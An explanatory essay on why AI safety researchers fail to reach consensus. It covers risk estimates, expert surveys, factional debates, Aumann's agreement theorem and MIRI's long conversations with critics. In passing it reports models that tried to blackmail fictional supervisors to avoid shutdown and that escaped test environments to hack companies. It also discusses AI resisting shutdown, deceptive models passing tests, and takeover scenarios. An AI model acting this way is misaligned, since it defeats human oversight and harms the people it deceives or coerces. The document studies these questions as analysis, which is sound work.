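# Why AI safety researchers find it hard to reach consensus, and which tools might help

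## What researchers disagree about, and what consensus would mean

AI safety researchers study how advanced artificial intelligence could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Some do technical work, such as testing AI models for dangerous abilities, trying to work out what happens inside neural networks, and looking for ways to make a system reliably pursue the aims people intend for it, which is the problem of alignment. Others work on regulation, company policy and agreements between states. Many worry most about an existential catastrophe, which the philosopher Toby Ord defines as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. His definition covers human extinction and also a collapse, or a loss of control over the future, from which humanity never recovers.

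People who have studied this risk for years disagree about how large it is. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists estimates that range from 0% for Yann LeCun, the former chief AI scientist at Meta, through about 50% for the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, to almost 100% for Eliezer Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. "P(doom)" is the field's informal name for the probability that AI causes such a catastrophe. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose leading researchers consider catastrophe from advanced AI very likely. These estimates depend on several separate disputed questions, and someone can be optimistic about one and pessimistic about another.

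One disagreement is about when AI will match people at most intellectual work, and how fast it will improve after that. This is hard to settle partly because researchers define the milestone differently. Some mean a system that does nearly all economically valuable thinking more cheaply than a person. Others mean a system that outperforms the best scientists at research, and the two could arrive years apart. An early date alarms people mainly because it leaves less time to learn how to control such a system.

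Researchers also disagree about whether such a system would acquire harmful goals. A central argument for worry is based on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as keeping themselves running. An AI with a slightly wrong goal might then resist being switched off. Skeptics reply that AI lacks the drives that would lead it to do harm because it was designed rather than evolved. *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), from TVW, a public affairs broadcaster in Washington State, mentions reports of models that tried to blackmail fictional supervisors to avoid a shutdown, and of others that escaped their test environments and hacked real companies. Such reports give concrete examples of the worrying behavior, but a skeptic can still attribute it to how the developers set up the test.

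Researchers also disagree about whether people could correct mistakes in time. Engineers usually make a technology safe by letting it fail on a small scale and repairing what went wrong. That works for AI as long as the failures stay small and the system doesn't prevent repairs. If a very capable system could hide its faults or copy itself out of reach, people might be unable to fix it after the first serious failure.

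What to do depends partly on these answers. Some researchers want governments to slow or halt the development of the most powerful systems. Others think a halt is unrealistic or would hand the lead to less careful developers, and would rather build carefully while the race goes on. According to TVW, LeCun sees a different danger, the capture and central control of AI. Some skeptics fear that safety rules would favor the largest companies. There are more than two camps, and *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026) describes a range of competing voices and ideologies.

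### Two studies of the spread

Euan McLean's *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 AI safety experts, held between March 2023 and February 2024. McLean asked what the first human-level AI would look like, how AI could cause an existential catastrophe, what might prevent one, and which mistakes the field had made. The experts were asked to give their own views without deferring to others. The field was more split than McLean had expected. Seven respondents thought the first human-level AI would resemble the language models of the day, with improvements, while four expected something quite different. Seven gave some credence to the standard story, in which a misaligned system seizes control, and two explicitly rejected it. Three wanted to slow AI development in some way, and three thought that campaigning for a pause was a mistake.

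Even those who accepted the risk pictured different disasters. Nora Belrose gave about a 1% chance to an AI takeover and about 5% to permanent, extreme inequality. Gillian Hadfield feared that AI systems that cannot follow social and legal rules would destroy the trust that banks and courts depend on. Daniel Filan imagined an economy run by AI in which humans live on in something like a wildlife preserve, perhaps Australia.

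McLean warned readers to take the counts lightly. The questions shifted as the interviews went on and not every topic came up every time, so "seven held this view" does not mean that the other ten rejected it. Everyone in the sample already took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously. No one from MIRI took part; McLean approached some of its staff, but none was available. That gap matters because many respondents criticized MIRI, and nine complained of too much reliance on abstract arguments, chiefly those of Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Aaron Scher of MIRI told TVW that superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than all humans, would go "catastrophically wrong" if people built it with current methods and understanding. With both the skeptics and the most pessimistic institute absent, the interviews probably understate the range of views.

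Severin Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed a wider population. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and received 111 responses. The answers fell into two clusters, which Field calls worldviews. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to believe that future systems will have no goals of their own, that developers can simply switch them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected drives for self-preservation to emerge. In the whole sample, 35% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", and 51% expected self-preservation drives.

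Field's two best-known figures need some care because the abstract and the detailed results differ. In the abstract, 78% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but the results table gives 77%. The abstract also reports that only 21% "had heard of" instrumental convergence. In the detailed results, 21% is the share who knew the concept well or knew a fair amount about it, while 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it. So at least 37% had heard the term, and probably more.

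Field infers from such gaps that skepticism about AI risk may stem more from unfamiliarity with the safety literature than from disagreement with its premises. The evidence for this is thin. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated with rejecting the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated, but only at 0.23, which corresponds to about 5% of the variation in answers. The direction of causation is also unclear, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. In a small experiment, Field randomly assigned each participant one of four short passages: an argument by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, two other warnings about technology, or a news article that served as a baseline. Opinions moved slightly toward concern, but too little to establish an effect. Five minutes of reading is a weak test, but the result does not support the hope that a good explanation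 would close the gap in opinion.

The sample also limits what the survey can show. Only about one person in ten replied, and people interested in safety may have been more likely to reply. Safety researchers made up 9.3% of respondents, and most came from a single fellowship program. All nine of their average scores are multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven people represent the profession in the survey.

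### The argument over sides

In October 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark argued on LessWrong, a forum where much AI safety discussion takes place, that the AI safety community had split into two camps (Tegmark 2025, *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*). Camp A holds that superintelligence is inevitable, so its own company or country should build it first and build it safely. Camp B holds that nobody should race to build it. Tegmark cited two public statements as evidence. Members of both camps, including the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, had signed a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction. A 2025 statement called for a prohibition on superintelligence until it is safe and the public wants it. Tegmark offered the second statement to the chief executives of all the leading US AI companies, and none signed.

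Many readers accepted that the distinction was real but disliked the question in the title. One commenter, Raemon, worried that naming the groups would harden them, and objected to asking people to pick a side when they could examine a specific belief. Another commenter, on LessWrong, complained that Tegmark had left out their position, which was to seek global coordination, invest in safety in case that fails, and not expect a relatively responsible developer to stop alone. Defenders answered that leaving the distinction vague had done harm, because it let people who want to prevent superintelligence and people who want to build it appear to be allies.

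A reply a few days later, *Plan 1 and Plan 2* (2025), recast the camps as two plans, one to stop the race through international agreement and the other to make the arrival of superintelligence go well even if the race continues. A person can put more hope in one and still want the other to succeed. The few available numbers also fit a spectrum better than two camps. A commenter on a copy of Tegmark's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum reported a poll with 39 votes: 13% wanted nobody ever to build artificial general intelligence, 26% wanted some kind of pause now, 21% a pause once AI crosses some threshold, 31% other regulation, and 5% acceleration in a safe US laboratory. The poll is tiny, and another commenter pointed out that no large donor had voted in it.

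### Four kinds of consensus

Consensus can mean that a group agrees on probabilities, on what its dispute depends on, on wording, or on action, and each kind of agreement can happen without the others. The people who signed the same sentence in 2023 and split in 2025 had agreed only on wording.

Most people expect consensus to mean agreement on probabilities, and the field is far from it. A 2023 survey asked AI researchers for the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2% from 1,321 people. The mean is three times the median because a minority gave very high estimates, so the 5% is a midpoint and not a shared belief. When the organizers of that event, held at Harvard, asked their self-selected audience a similar question,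 the average was 50.5%. Long discussion does not reliably bring estimates closer. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together one group with a median forecast of 20% and another with 0.12%, and the two stayed far apart. One basic obstacle, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), is that there is no standard method for calculating such a number. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, found more disagreement on risks such as misalignment, where no historical frequencies exist to calibrate a guess.

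Researchers whose estimates differ can still agree on the cruxes of their dispute. A crux is a claim or future event that would change a person's view on the main question if it turned out differently. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, and compared LeCun's with Yampolskiy's. Both men treat extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI capabilities will grow gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace, and whether a world with many well-behaved AIs could recover from a catastrophic failure. Across the podcast's debate on existential risk, 40% of the basic points of conflict were claims about cause and effect, 26% were forecasts, and 11% concerned values.

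The list shows where LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree, but they appeared in separate episodes, and neither has endorsed it or said he would change his mind if the other proved right about an item on it. The software also had to supply unstated premises for about three-quarters of all the conclusions it analyzed. If the two men did accept such a list, researchers would know which experiments were worth running, which may be more useful to a science than a shared percentage.

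Agreement on wording is easier to get and commits people to less. The 2023 statement said that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. People could sign it whether they thought the risk was 2% or 90%, and whether they wanted a ban or a larger safety budget. Field's survey shows that people can agree with a sentence and still disagree about how serious the risk is. In it, 77% said that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% said that such risks are overstated, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both. Agreed wording is still useful, because a list of signatures can show a politician who has never heard of alignment that the worry is respectable. Expert reports serve a similar purpose at greater length. The 2025 statement was more specific and lost some signatories as a result.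 One commenter would have signed only its first clause, and another, who appeared to work at OpenAI, refused because superintelligence has no agreed definition.

Researchers can agree on what to do without sharing a theory. In September 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI, which are close rivals, had both committed to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". Suppose this measure is worthwhile whenever the risk of catastrophe exceeds 1%. Then someone who puts the risk at 5% and someone who puts it at 95% can both support it without settling anything else. Similarly, some people in Tegmark's Camp B never want superintelligence and others want it once it is safe, but both groups want a moratorium now.

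Agreement on action is the most useful kind for a government that has to make a decision this month. But people can fail to agree on action even when they hold the same beliefs. Rodriguez, in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, observes that every AI company might think a slowdown safer and still refuse to go first, because its rivals would take its customers and researchers. People who are all alarmed about AI can also disagree about tactics. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, wants dangerous AI development stopped soon, but disagrees with those around her about whether excessive regulation is a serious danger and whether involving the public is risky.

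### The case for keeping disagreement

Some researchers think the field already agrees too much. Four of the people McLean interviewed said that many in AI safety do not think enough for themselves and adopt the views of a few leading figures, such as Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. If those few are wrong, much of the field will be too. This agreement can also mislead outsiders, who may assume that people reached their views independently when most copied them from the same few leaders.

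Filan said that, not long before the interviews, many people expected the first generally intelligent system to look like AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go. Expectations shifted to language models after those succeeded, and Filan suspected that the field might be making the same mistake again. If everyone had planned all safety research around systems like AlphaGo, much of that work would not have applied to the systems that companies went on to build.

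Research also benefits when people pursue different approaches. McLean's respondents named mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer neural networks, as a promising direction more often than any other, with six in favor and two against. Ajeya Cotra thought the field should put relatively more effort into testing models from the outside, which already gives results, while Evan Hubinger held that only interpretability could rule out deception by a model. Both kinds of work can go ahead without settling this disagreement. A commenter on *Plan 1 and Plan 2* argued that how neglected a possibility is should count for more than how likely it seems. The first ten researchers on a neglected problem will usually find more than the next ten on a crowded one, so some effort is wasted if everyone works on the most probable answer.

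The argument is weaker for policy, where one group's bet can make another's less likely to succeed. In 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander criticized campaigners who urge AI companies to stop unilaterally and worried employees to resign. Alexander supports a global pause, but he argues that many actions that make one more likely also reduce the chances of survival if no pause comes, because the world will then depend on companies whose staff take alignment seriously. Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop. An employee who shares both men's fears still has to decide whether to resign.

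## Why sincere and informed people can fail to converge

Two honest people who have seen different evidence will naturally disagree. It is harder to explain why they would still disagree after learning each other's opinions. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that under certain assumptions they cannot. AI safety researchers know a good deal about each other's opinions and still disagree, so at least one of those assumptions must fail for them. It matters which one, because more discussion can fix only some of these failures.

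### Aumann's agreement theorem

The mathematician Robert Aumann considered two people who reason as Bayesians. A Bayesian assigns a probability to every possible state of the world. When new information rules out some states, a Bayesian discards them and scales up the probabilities of the rest so that they add up to 1 again. Someone's probability for a claim is called their prior before they see the evidence and their posterior afterwards.

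Under Aumann's agreement theorem, if two people have the same prior and their posteriors for some event are common knowledge, those posteriors are equal. Common knowledge is a demanding condition. Both people must know the two posteriors, each must know that the other knows them, each must know that the other knows this too, and so on without end. According to Aumann, two people reach common knowledge if they tell each other their posteriors and trust each other.

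In symbols, let Ω be the set of possible states, p the shared prior and A the event in dispute. Person 1's information divides Ω into cells, and person 1 learns only which cell contains the true state ω. If P₁(ω) is that cell, person 1's posterior is

q₁ = p(A ∩ P₁(ω)) / p(P₁(ω)),

which is the share of the cell's probability that belongs to states where A happens. Person 2 divides Ω differently and arrives at q₂ in the same way. The theorem is that if q₁ and q₂ are common knowledge at ω, then q₁ = q₂.

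The proof uses the fact that, when the posteriors are common knowledge, there is a set of states P that contains the true state and consists of whole cells of person 1 and also of whole cells of person 2. Neither posterior varies within P. Since person 1's posterior is q₁ in every cell of P, adding up those cells gives p(A ∩ P) = q₁p(P). Adding up person 2's cells gives p(A ∩ P) = q₂p(P), so q₁ = q₂. Informally, two people who knew only that the true state was in P would have the same information and so the same opinion, and whatever else they privately know has not moved either of them from that opinion.

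### How an exchange of numbers can produce agreement

Aumann's proof applies to people whose opinions are already common knowledge. *We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) shows how their opinions could become common knowledge. If each person's information partition has finitely many cells, they can take turns announcing their posteriors and revising them, and they will eventually reach the same one.

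In a small example, there are nine equally likely states, numbered 1 to 9. Anna and Ben want to know whether the true state is 3 or 4. It is actually 1. Anna learns only which of the groups {1,2,3}, {4,5,6} and {7,8,9} contains the true state. Ben learns only which of {1,2,3,4}, {5,6,7,8} and {9} contains it. Anna therefore knows that the state is 1, 2 or 3, and gives a probability of 1/3 that it is 3 or 4. Ben knows that it is 1, 2, 3 or 4, and gives a probability of 1/2.

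Anna and Ben can each already work out the other's number. In every state that Anna considers possible, Ben's answer is 1/2. In every state that Ben considers possible, Anna's answer is 1/3, because {4,5,6} also contains one of the two winning states. But Ben cannot rule out state 4, in which Anna would not know whether his answer was 1/2 or 0. So both know the two numbers, but the numbers are not common knowledge, which is why Anna and Ben can disagree at this point.

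Anna speaks first and announces 1/3. In state 7, 8 or 9 she would have said 0, so everyone can now rule those out. Ben announces 1/2. In state 5 or 6 he would have said 0, so only states 1 to 4 remain. Anna announces 1/3 again, which rules out state 4, because in that state she would have begun with {4,5,6}, used Ben's answer to eliminate 5 and 6, and announced 1. Ben now knows that the state is 1, 2 or 3, so he announces 1/3 and Anna repeats it.

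Ben changes his mind because Anna repeats her estimate of 1/3, which an observer might have taken for stubbornness. Such repetition can last much longer. *We Can't Disagree Forever* also shows that for any n there are cases in which both people repeat the same conflicting posteriors for n − 1 steps and agree at the next one.

Two people can agree on a probability and still both be badly informed. A LessWrong review of *We Can't Disagree Forever* gives an example in which two people each roll a die in private and estimate the probability that their results match. Both say 1/6 before and after rolling, so they agree, but if either revealed their roll, the other would know the answer. Researchers who exchange only their p(doom) estimates could likewise settle on a shared number and miss what they would have learned by exchanging their reasons. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) lists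 as an open question under what conditions the agreed estimate is roughly correct.

*The Complexity of Agreement* (Aaronson, 2005) gives an upper limit on how many messages two people with a common prior need to reach approximate agreement. About 1/(δε²) messages are enough to bring their estimates within ε of each other, except with probability δ. For estimates within ten percentage points with 90% probability, that is 1,000 messages, up to a constant factor. Each message can be as short as two bits, and the limit does not grow with the amount each person knows. This result is close to the opposite of the conjecture Aaronson started from, which was that honest people disagree because reaching agreement would take too long. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) extends bounds of this kind to people estimating several quantities at once.

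The computing time in Aaronson's procedure, however, is exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶), which is a billion in the same example. He accepts that this is impractical and expects improvements. Even with improvements, the procedure would plainly differ from ordinary conversation. Suppose Ben gives useful quantum computers a 5% chance of arriving by 2050, and Anna replies that she gives them 90%. If they are Bayesians with a common prior, Anna should expect her reply to move Ben to 90% on average. He might end at 85% or 95%, depending on what else he knows, but she should not expect him to move only to 15%. In practice, people who tell a colleague their p(doom) expect a smaller effect.

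### Whether lasting disagreement is dishonest

Cowen and Hanson (2004) argue in *Are Disagreements Honest?* that Aumann's agreement theorem still holds when most of its assumptions are made more realistic. People can be slightly unsure of each other's opinions, because small doubts about whether someone is honest or has understood the question justify only a small difference between their estimates. People can also be biased, as long as each has a "rational core" that treats the output of the rest of the mind as data to correct, as a sensible chief executive treats reports from unreliable staff.

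Bayesians who start from different priors can disagree forever. Cowen and Hanson attribute the disagreements people actually have to priors that favor one's own reasoning over other people's. They cite a survey in which 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague, and another in which almost half of the sociologists expected to become one of the top ten leaders of their field. Yet people criticize others for favoring their own judgment, for example when a judge refuses to step aside from a case in which he has an interest. Cowen and Hanson call a disagreement dishonest if it arises mainly because people violate standards they hold others to, and they tentatively conclude that most disagreements are dishonest.

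Cowen and Hanson's word "dishonest" is harsh, since they think most people deceive themselves and sincerely believe what they say. Their evidence is also indirect. They cite surveys of professors and sociologists showing that people overrate themselves, but they do not measure how much of any particular dispute this explains.

Aumann had already suggested a gentler explanation, that even people who respect each other's intelligence may suspect each other of systematic biases in handling evidence. Similarly, *Aumann's Agreement Revisited* describes how two people who share a prior about the question can still fail to agree if they have different priors about each other's rationality. In AI safety, skeptics think the pessimists rely too much on abstract argument, and pessimists think the skeptics have read too little of the safety literature. But Cowen and Hanson's point about small doubts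 still applies. To keep an estimate far from a colleague's on these grounds, a researcher must consider the colleague quite unreliable, and should be able to say why.

Aaronson rejects the assumption of a common prior. He writes that Sunday school lessons help to set five-year-olds' priors, rather than updating a shared prior over all possible religions. Defenders of the common prior reply that any such influence is more evidence. If two people differ because they had different teachers, one can go back to before they met those teachers and treat the lessons as information they received later. Cowen and Hanson follow this argument back to conception, and point out that DNA is too small to encode opinions on every topic people argue about. Aaronson answers that nothing in physics, biology or mathematics picks out one prior that everyone ought to start with. He concludes only that understanding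 what someone else's prior implies does not oblige a person to adopt it, not that all priors are equally good.

Hanson's *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (2006) limits how far differing priors can justify disagreement. A person who trusts their own prior over someone else's needs some reason to think it came from a process that tracks the truth better. A researcher who has been right about AI progress for a decade may have such a reason. But nobody has a track record on existential catastrophe, because none has happened, and success at short-range forecasts of AI capabilities may not carry over. This seems to be the strongest part of the case against disagreement. It makes "I simply start from a different place" an incomplete answer, though it does not show that either side is arguing in bad faith.

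### What happens when people with different priors see the same evidence

The effect of different priors is easiest to see in odds. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.25. The strength of evidence is measured by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A Bayesian multiplies the old odds by the likelihood ratio to get the new odds.

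The Forecasting Research Institute brought together two groups, one concerned about AI and one skeptical, whose median forecasts of an AI catastrophe were 20% and 0.12%. These forecasts correspond to odds of 0.25 and about 0.0012, which differ by a factor of about 208. If both groups agreed that a test result was ten times more probable in a world where AI causes a catastrophe than in one where it does not, their odds would rise to 2.5 and 0.012, or probabilities of about 71% and 1.2%. The gap between them would grow from about 20 percentage points to about 70 even though they interpreted the evidence in the same way, and their odds would still differ by a factor of 208.

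More evidence of the same strength would eventually bring the percentages together, provided that each result is independent of the others:

| Results seen, each with a likelihood ratio of 10 | Concerned group | Skeptical group | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.12% | 19.9 |
| 1 | 71.4% | 1.2% | 70.2 |
| 2 | 96.2% | 10.7% | 85.4 |
| 3 | 99.6% | 54.6% | 45.0 |
| 4 | 99.96% | 92.3% | 7.6 |

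The gap between the groups is widest after two results. Someone who stopped the exercise there might report that the evidence had polarized them, even though both had become more worried and further results would bring them closer together. Narrowing the gap also takes a lot of evidence. Four independent results, each 10 times more probable if the claim is true than if it is false, are together 10,000 times more probable if it is true, and few findings about AI are nearly that strong.

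The calculation also assumes that the groups agree on the ratio, but they often dispute it. For example, a worried researcher may think that models' attempts to blackmail fictional supervisors are ten times more probable if advanced AI will be dangerous. A skeptic who blames the design of the test may think them equally probable either way, a ratio of 1. The worried researcher then moves from 20% to 71% while the skeptic stays at 0.12%, and their odds now differ by a factor of about 2,080. In Aumann's model this, too, counts as a difference in priors, because a prior over complete states of the world already includes how each kind of evidence relates to each claim. Such differences tend to occur together, in groups that Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists skeptical of the standard story, call worldviews.

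Discussion can show researchers that their priors differ and supply evidence that slowly outweighs the difference, but it can't remove the difference directly. Several other obstacles would remain even among researchers who started from the same prior, and discussion helps with some of these more than others.

### Causes that more talk could reduce

Some of the evidence about advanced AI is available only to employees of the leading companies, who can see unreleased models and unpublished test results. Anthropic and OpenAI implicitly acknowledged this gap when they promised outside evaluators employee-like access.

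An example of Aumann's shows why hearing an insider's conclusion is not as good as seeing the evidence. Two people start out treating every possible bias of a coin as equally likely. Each tosses it in private and then states the probability that the next toss will be heads. One says 2/3 and the other 1/3. The first may have tossed once and got heads, or four times and got three heads. If both tossed once, the right pooled answer is 1/2. If the 2/3 came from four tosses and the 1/3 from one, it is 4/7. Without knowing how much evidence lies behind the other's number, each may be inclined to give more weight to their own. An outsider who hears that an employee is alarmed likewise cannot tell whether the alarm comes from one odd transcript or a year of experiments.

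Sharing private evidence would help if researchers were always free to do it. But Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, note that sharing information is often difficult, and that disclosure can itself be the act in dispute. A researcher who finds a cheap way to make models more dangerous might convince skeptics by publishing it, but might also cause the harm. Private evidence probably explains little of the widest disagreements, though. It is hard to see, for instance, how an unpublished result from today's models could show LeCun and Yampolskiy whether a world of many AIs could recover from a disaster.

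Talk can also bring out intuitions that people have not put into words. Koçak and colleagues found many unstated premises in podcast arguments. Their count overstates the problem, because speakers skip steps that they could easily fill in, but some of the missing steps are probably hard to articulate even for the person who relies on them. An assumption about what AI will be like may be one such step. The field used to expect an AI like AlphaGo. Someone who pictures a game-playing program that pursues a single score will find it obvious that an AI might resist being switched off, while someone who pictures a chatbot may find the same argument bizarre. Both may fail to notice how much their reaction depends on the kind of AI they are picturing.

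Cowen and Hanson think such differences should make people more willing to listen. Anyone's opinion depends partly on their style of analysis and on what they have been thinking about lately, so a truth-seeker should want to average over many minds. Exchanging probabilities won't achieve this, because people are bad at inferring the observations and reasoning behind them. The LessWrong review gives the example of someone who hears that another person's credence has moved to 70%, tries to work out what that person must have seen, and fails. People have to explain what they observed and how it led to their conclusion. That takes time, and Bostrom and colleagues observe that people often still disagree about whether a project is worthwhile after everyone has received the relevant facts and had a chance to deliberate.

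### Causes that talk leaves in place

Astronomers who disagree about whether an asteroid will hit the Earth can measure its orbit again and apply physics that both sides accept. AI safety researchers cannot run experiments on a superintelligence, because none exists. They can test current models, but then they must argue about whether the results will hold for much more capable ones. When a test is easy and decisive, people have usually run it and stopped arguing, so the remaining questions are disproportionately ones nobody knows how to test. That may be why the 272 experts mentioned earlier disagreed more about risks with no historical frequencies.

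Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reached a harsher verdict after reviewing 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. They describe the scenarios in this literature as speculation that nobody can prove or disprove, and that readers can judge only by how plausible its assumptions are. This verdict is too sweeping for the whole field, because researchers have tested some claims, such as the claim that models will resist shutdown under given conditions. The review also covers only papers indexed in two academic databases by September 2024, and it leaves out the blogs and forums where much of the argument takes place. But the verdict is right about the most disputed step, from the behavior of existing systems to the fate of humanity. Discussion cannot supply the observations needed to test that step, though it can help people agree in advance on which observations would count.

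Researchers also lack a shared standard for good work. People in the field often call alignment "pre-paradigmatic", a term that goes back to the philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn. In a mature science, researchers share a paradigm, so they agree on which problems matter, which methods are sound and what a solution looks like. Two chemists who disagree about a reaction mostly agree about which experiment would settle it. Alignment researchers may disagree about whether a result is progress at all, as Cotra and Hubinger might over tests of a model's outward behavior. If a model passes every test, someone who expects a deceptive model to pass them too will be much less reassured than someone who trusts the tests.

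The review by Bareis and colleagues offers some evidence that the field is pre-paradigmatic. They found a fragmented literature in which authors do not agree even on what AI is. Some papers define it by performance in contests against humans, while others make consciousness or self-awareness the point at which AI escapes control. Many safety researchers would reject consciousness as a criterion, since a system could pursue a harmful goal without feeling anything. The review therefore partly reflects differences in how philosophers, engineers and social scientists write, and is weaker evidence of disagreement among people who work on alignment every day. A common standard usually comes from work that succeeds so clearly that others copy it, and discussion can prepare for such work but not replace it.

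Self-selection is another obstacle, because people already worried about AI are more likely to join communities that share their worry. The self-selected audience at the Harvard event gave an average estimate about three times the mean in the large survey of AI researchers, which gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. The questions and the people also differed in other ways, so selection may not explain the whole difference. Once inside a group, people hear more of the arguments that its members find convincing. Suppose ten good arguments exist on each side, and a forum has collected nine for alarm and three against. A reader who weighs all twelve fairly will still end up too worried, just as a forum with the opposite imbalance would leave its readers too calm.

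Selection also makes agreement within a camp look like stronger evidence than it is. The LessWrong review gives the example of a coin that lands on one side 90% of the time, though nobody knows which side. Someone flips it twice, and two people each see one flip, without knowing whether they saw the same one. Both see heads, and both conclude with 90% confidence that the coin favors heads. Their pooled confidence should rise to about 99% if they saw different flips, but stay at 90% if they saw the same one. Since they can't tell, they should be about 94% confident after comparing opinions. Similarly, ten safety researchers who share an opinion may have formed it from ten bodies of evidence or from one essay by Yudkowsky. Talking across camps would help, but people mostly talk within their own.

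Career and social incentives are the hardest cause to measure. An employee of an AI company has a salary and perhaps shares that depend on the view that building advanced AI is defensible. A campaigner or safety researcher may depend on donors who think the danger is urgent. None of the heads of the leading US AI companies signed the 2025 statement on superintelligence. This could be because money shaped their opinions, or because people who think superintelligence can be built safely are the ones who end up running such companies. *Are Disagreements Honest?* also describes a social incentive. People may respect a distinctive opinion more than fence-sitting, and several academics told Cowen and Hanson that trying to disagree less would feel dishonest or destroy their identity.

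When incentives drive a dispute, the usual methods of making peace can be counterproductive. *Disagreement Comes From the Dark World* argues that techniques for resolving personal conflicts find a compromise between what two people want. That works for deciding who washes the dishes, but if one researcher needs the risk to be high and another needs it to be low, a figure halfway between may satisfy both without being any closer to the truth.

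## Hundreds of hours of conversation between MIRI and its critics

In 2014 Nate Soares, now the president of MIRI, had some hope that people could settle the field's disagreements by staying in a room until they agreed. Over the following years he tried to reach agreement with several researchers whose views were far from MIRI's. He later estimated that he spent about 100 hours on this with Christiano, 40 with Daniel Dewey, 30 with Nick Beckstead, 20 with Holden Karnofsky and 15 with Tom Davidson. The last four worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded much of the field. Soares calls the numbers low-confidence guesses, and they include time spent reading and writing blog posts. They add up to 205 hours, but he thinks the figure for Christiano could be as low as 50 or as high as 200, and the one for Dewey could be over 100, so the total could be anywhere from about 155 to 365.

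Soares tried plain arguing, facilitated discussions, slow written exchanges and live written debate, but none of them noticeably sped up the resolution of old disagreements. By about 2017 he had decided that trying to converge with experienced researchers who had disagreed with him for years was not worth the time. A major reason was his experience with Christiano, whom he considers one of the field's most impressive researchers and who had spent a lot of time working with MIRI and trying to understand its views. If the two of them could not get much closer, Soares expected even less from an hour with someone who knew MIRI's arguments less well. He thinks Christiano should probably reach the same conclusion about him.

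This is one participant's recollection. Soares gives no probabilities from before and after the conversations, so readers can't tell how far anyone moved, or whether he moved as much as the others. He also chose hard cases. Two people who disagreed only because one had missed an argument would have settled the matter before it became a long-standing disagreement.

Soares admits that he is not especially good at explaining his views and that someone more skillful might have done better, though he has watched others try and fail too. He believes that small shifts happen and may add up. He still wants researchers to write down what they believe, and to argue with opponents occasionally, because opponents are good at finding weak points. He doesn't expect those opponents to change their minds, and thinks arguments do more to persuade bystanders.

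The failure to converge may also put outsiders off. One reader replied to Soares that machine learning engineers see a field with old disputes about basic questions and theories that have produced few distinctive predictions, and reasonably conclude that there is little point in engaging with it.

### The conversations of late 2021

In the autumn of 2021, MIRI set up channels on the chat service Discord and invited researchers from other groups to argue there. MIRI published the logs as a series and deliberately left them almost unedited. Participants typed to each other live, and some also wrote summaries and longer statements for the others to comment on. Most of the argument was between Yudkowsky and two other researchers, Christiano and Richard Ngo. Soares moderated the first debate, between Ngo and Yudkowsky.

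That debate was about "pivotal acts", meaning actions that would prevent any future AI from destroying the world. Yudkowsky argued that an AI able to carry one out would have to search through possible courses of events and choose those that scored highest by some measure. He calls this consequentialism and considers it very dangerous by default. Soares compared a plan to a laser beam that has to hit a small, distant target, and so must be refocused when it meets fog and redirected when it meets a mirror. People who try to switch the AI off are one more obstacle in the beam's path, so a plan that let them do so would have to correct for every kind of interference except theirs. Yudkowsky and Soares think such a plan would be very unnatural to build.

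Ngo doubted this notion of consequentialism was much use in predicting what a real AI would do. He expected fairly narrow systems to surpass people in many kinds of scientific research, and was optimistic about training AI with human feedback on tasks of limited scope. He pressed Yudkowsky for predictions made in advance, since anyone can fit a theory to events that have already happened. Yudkowsky seemed confused that Ngo cared about this. Ngo later wrote that this reaction had noticeably moved him toward thinking Yudkowsky's intuitions were less solid than Yudkowsky believed.

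The conversations with Christiano were mainly about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Christiano expected a soft takeoff. He thought that language models such as GPT-3 already contained the essential technology, and that adding computing power over the coming decades would make them steadily more useful. He applied the same reasoning to AI that improves AI. Such systems would take over the work from people as soon as they could do it faster, so the two speeds should be similar at the handover. In a later comment he guessed that the efficiency of AI doubled about once a year with people doing the research, and would double about every six months once AI did most of it. After that he expected each doubling to take less time than the one before.

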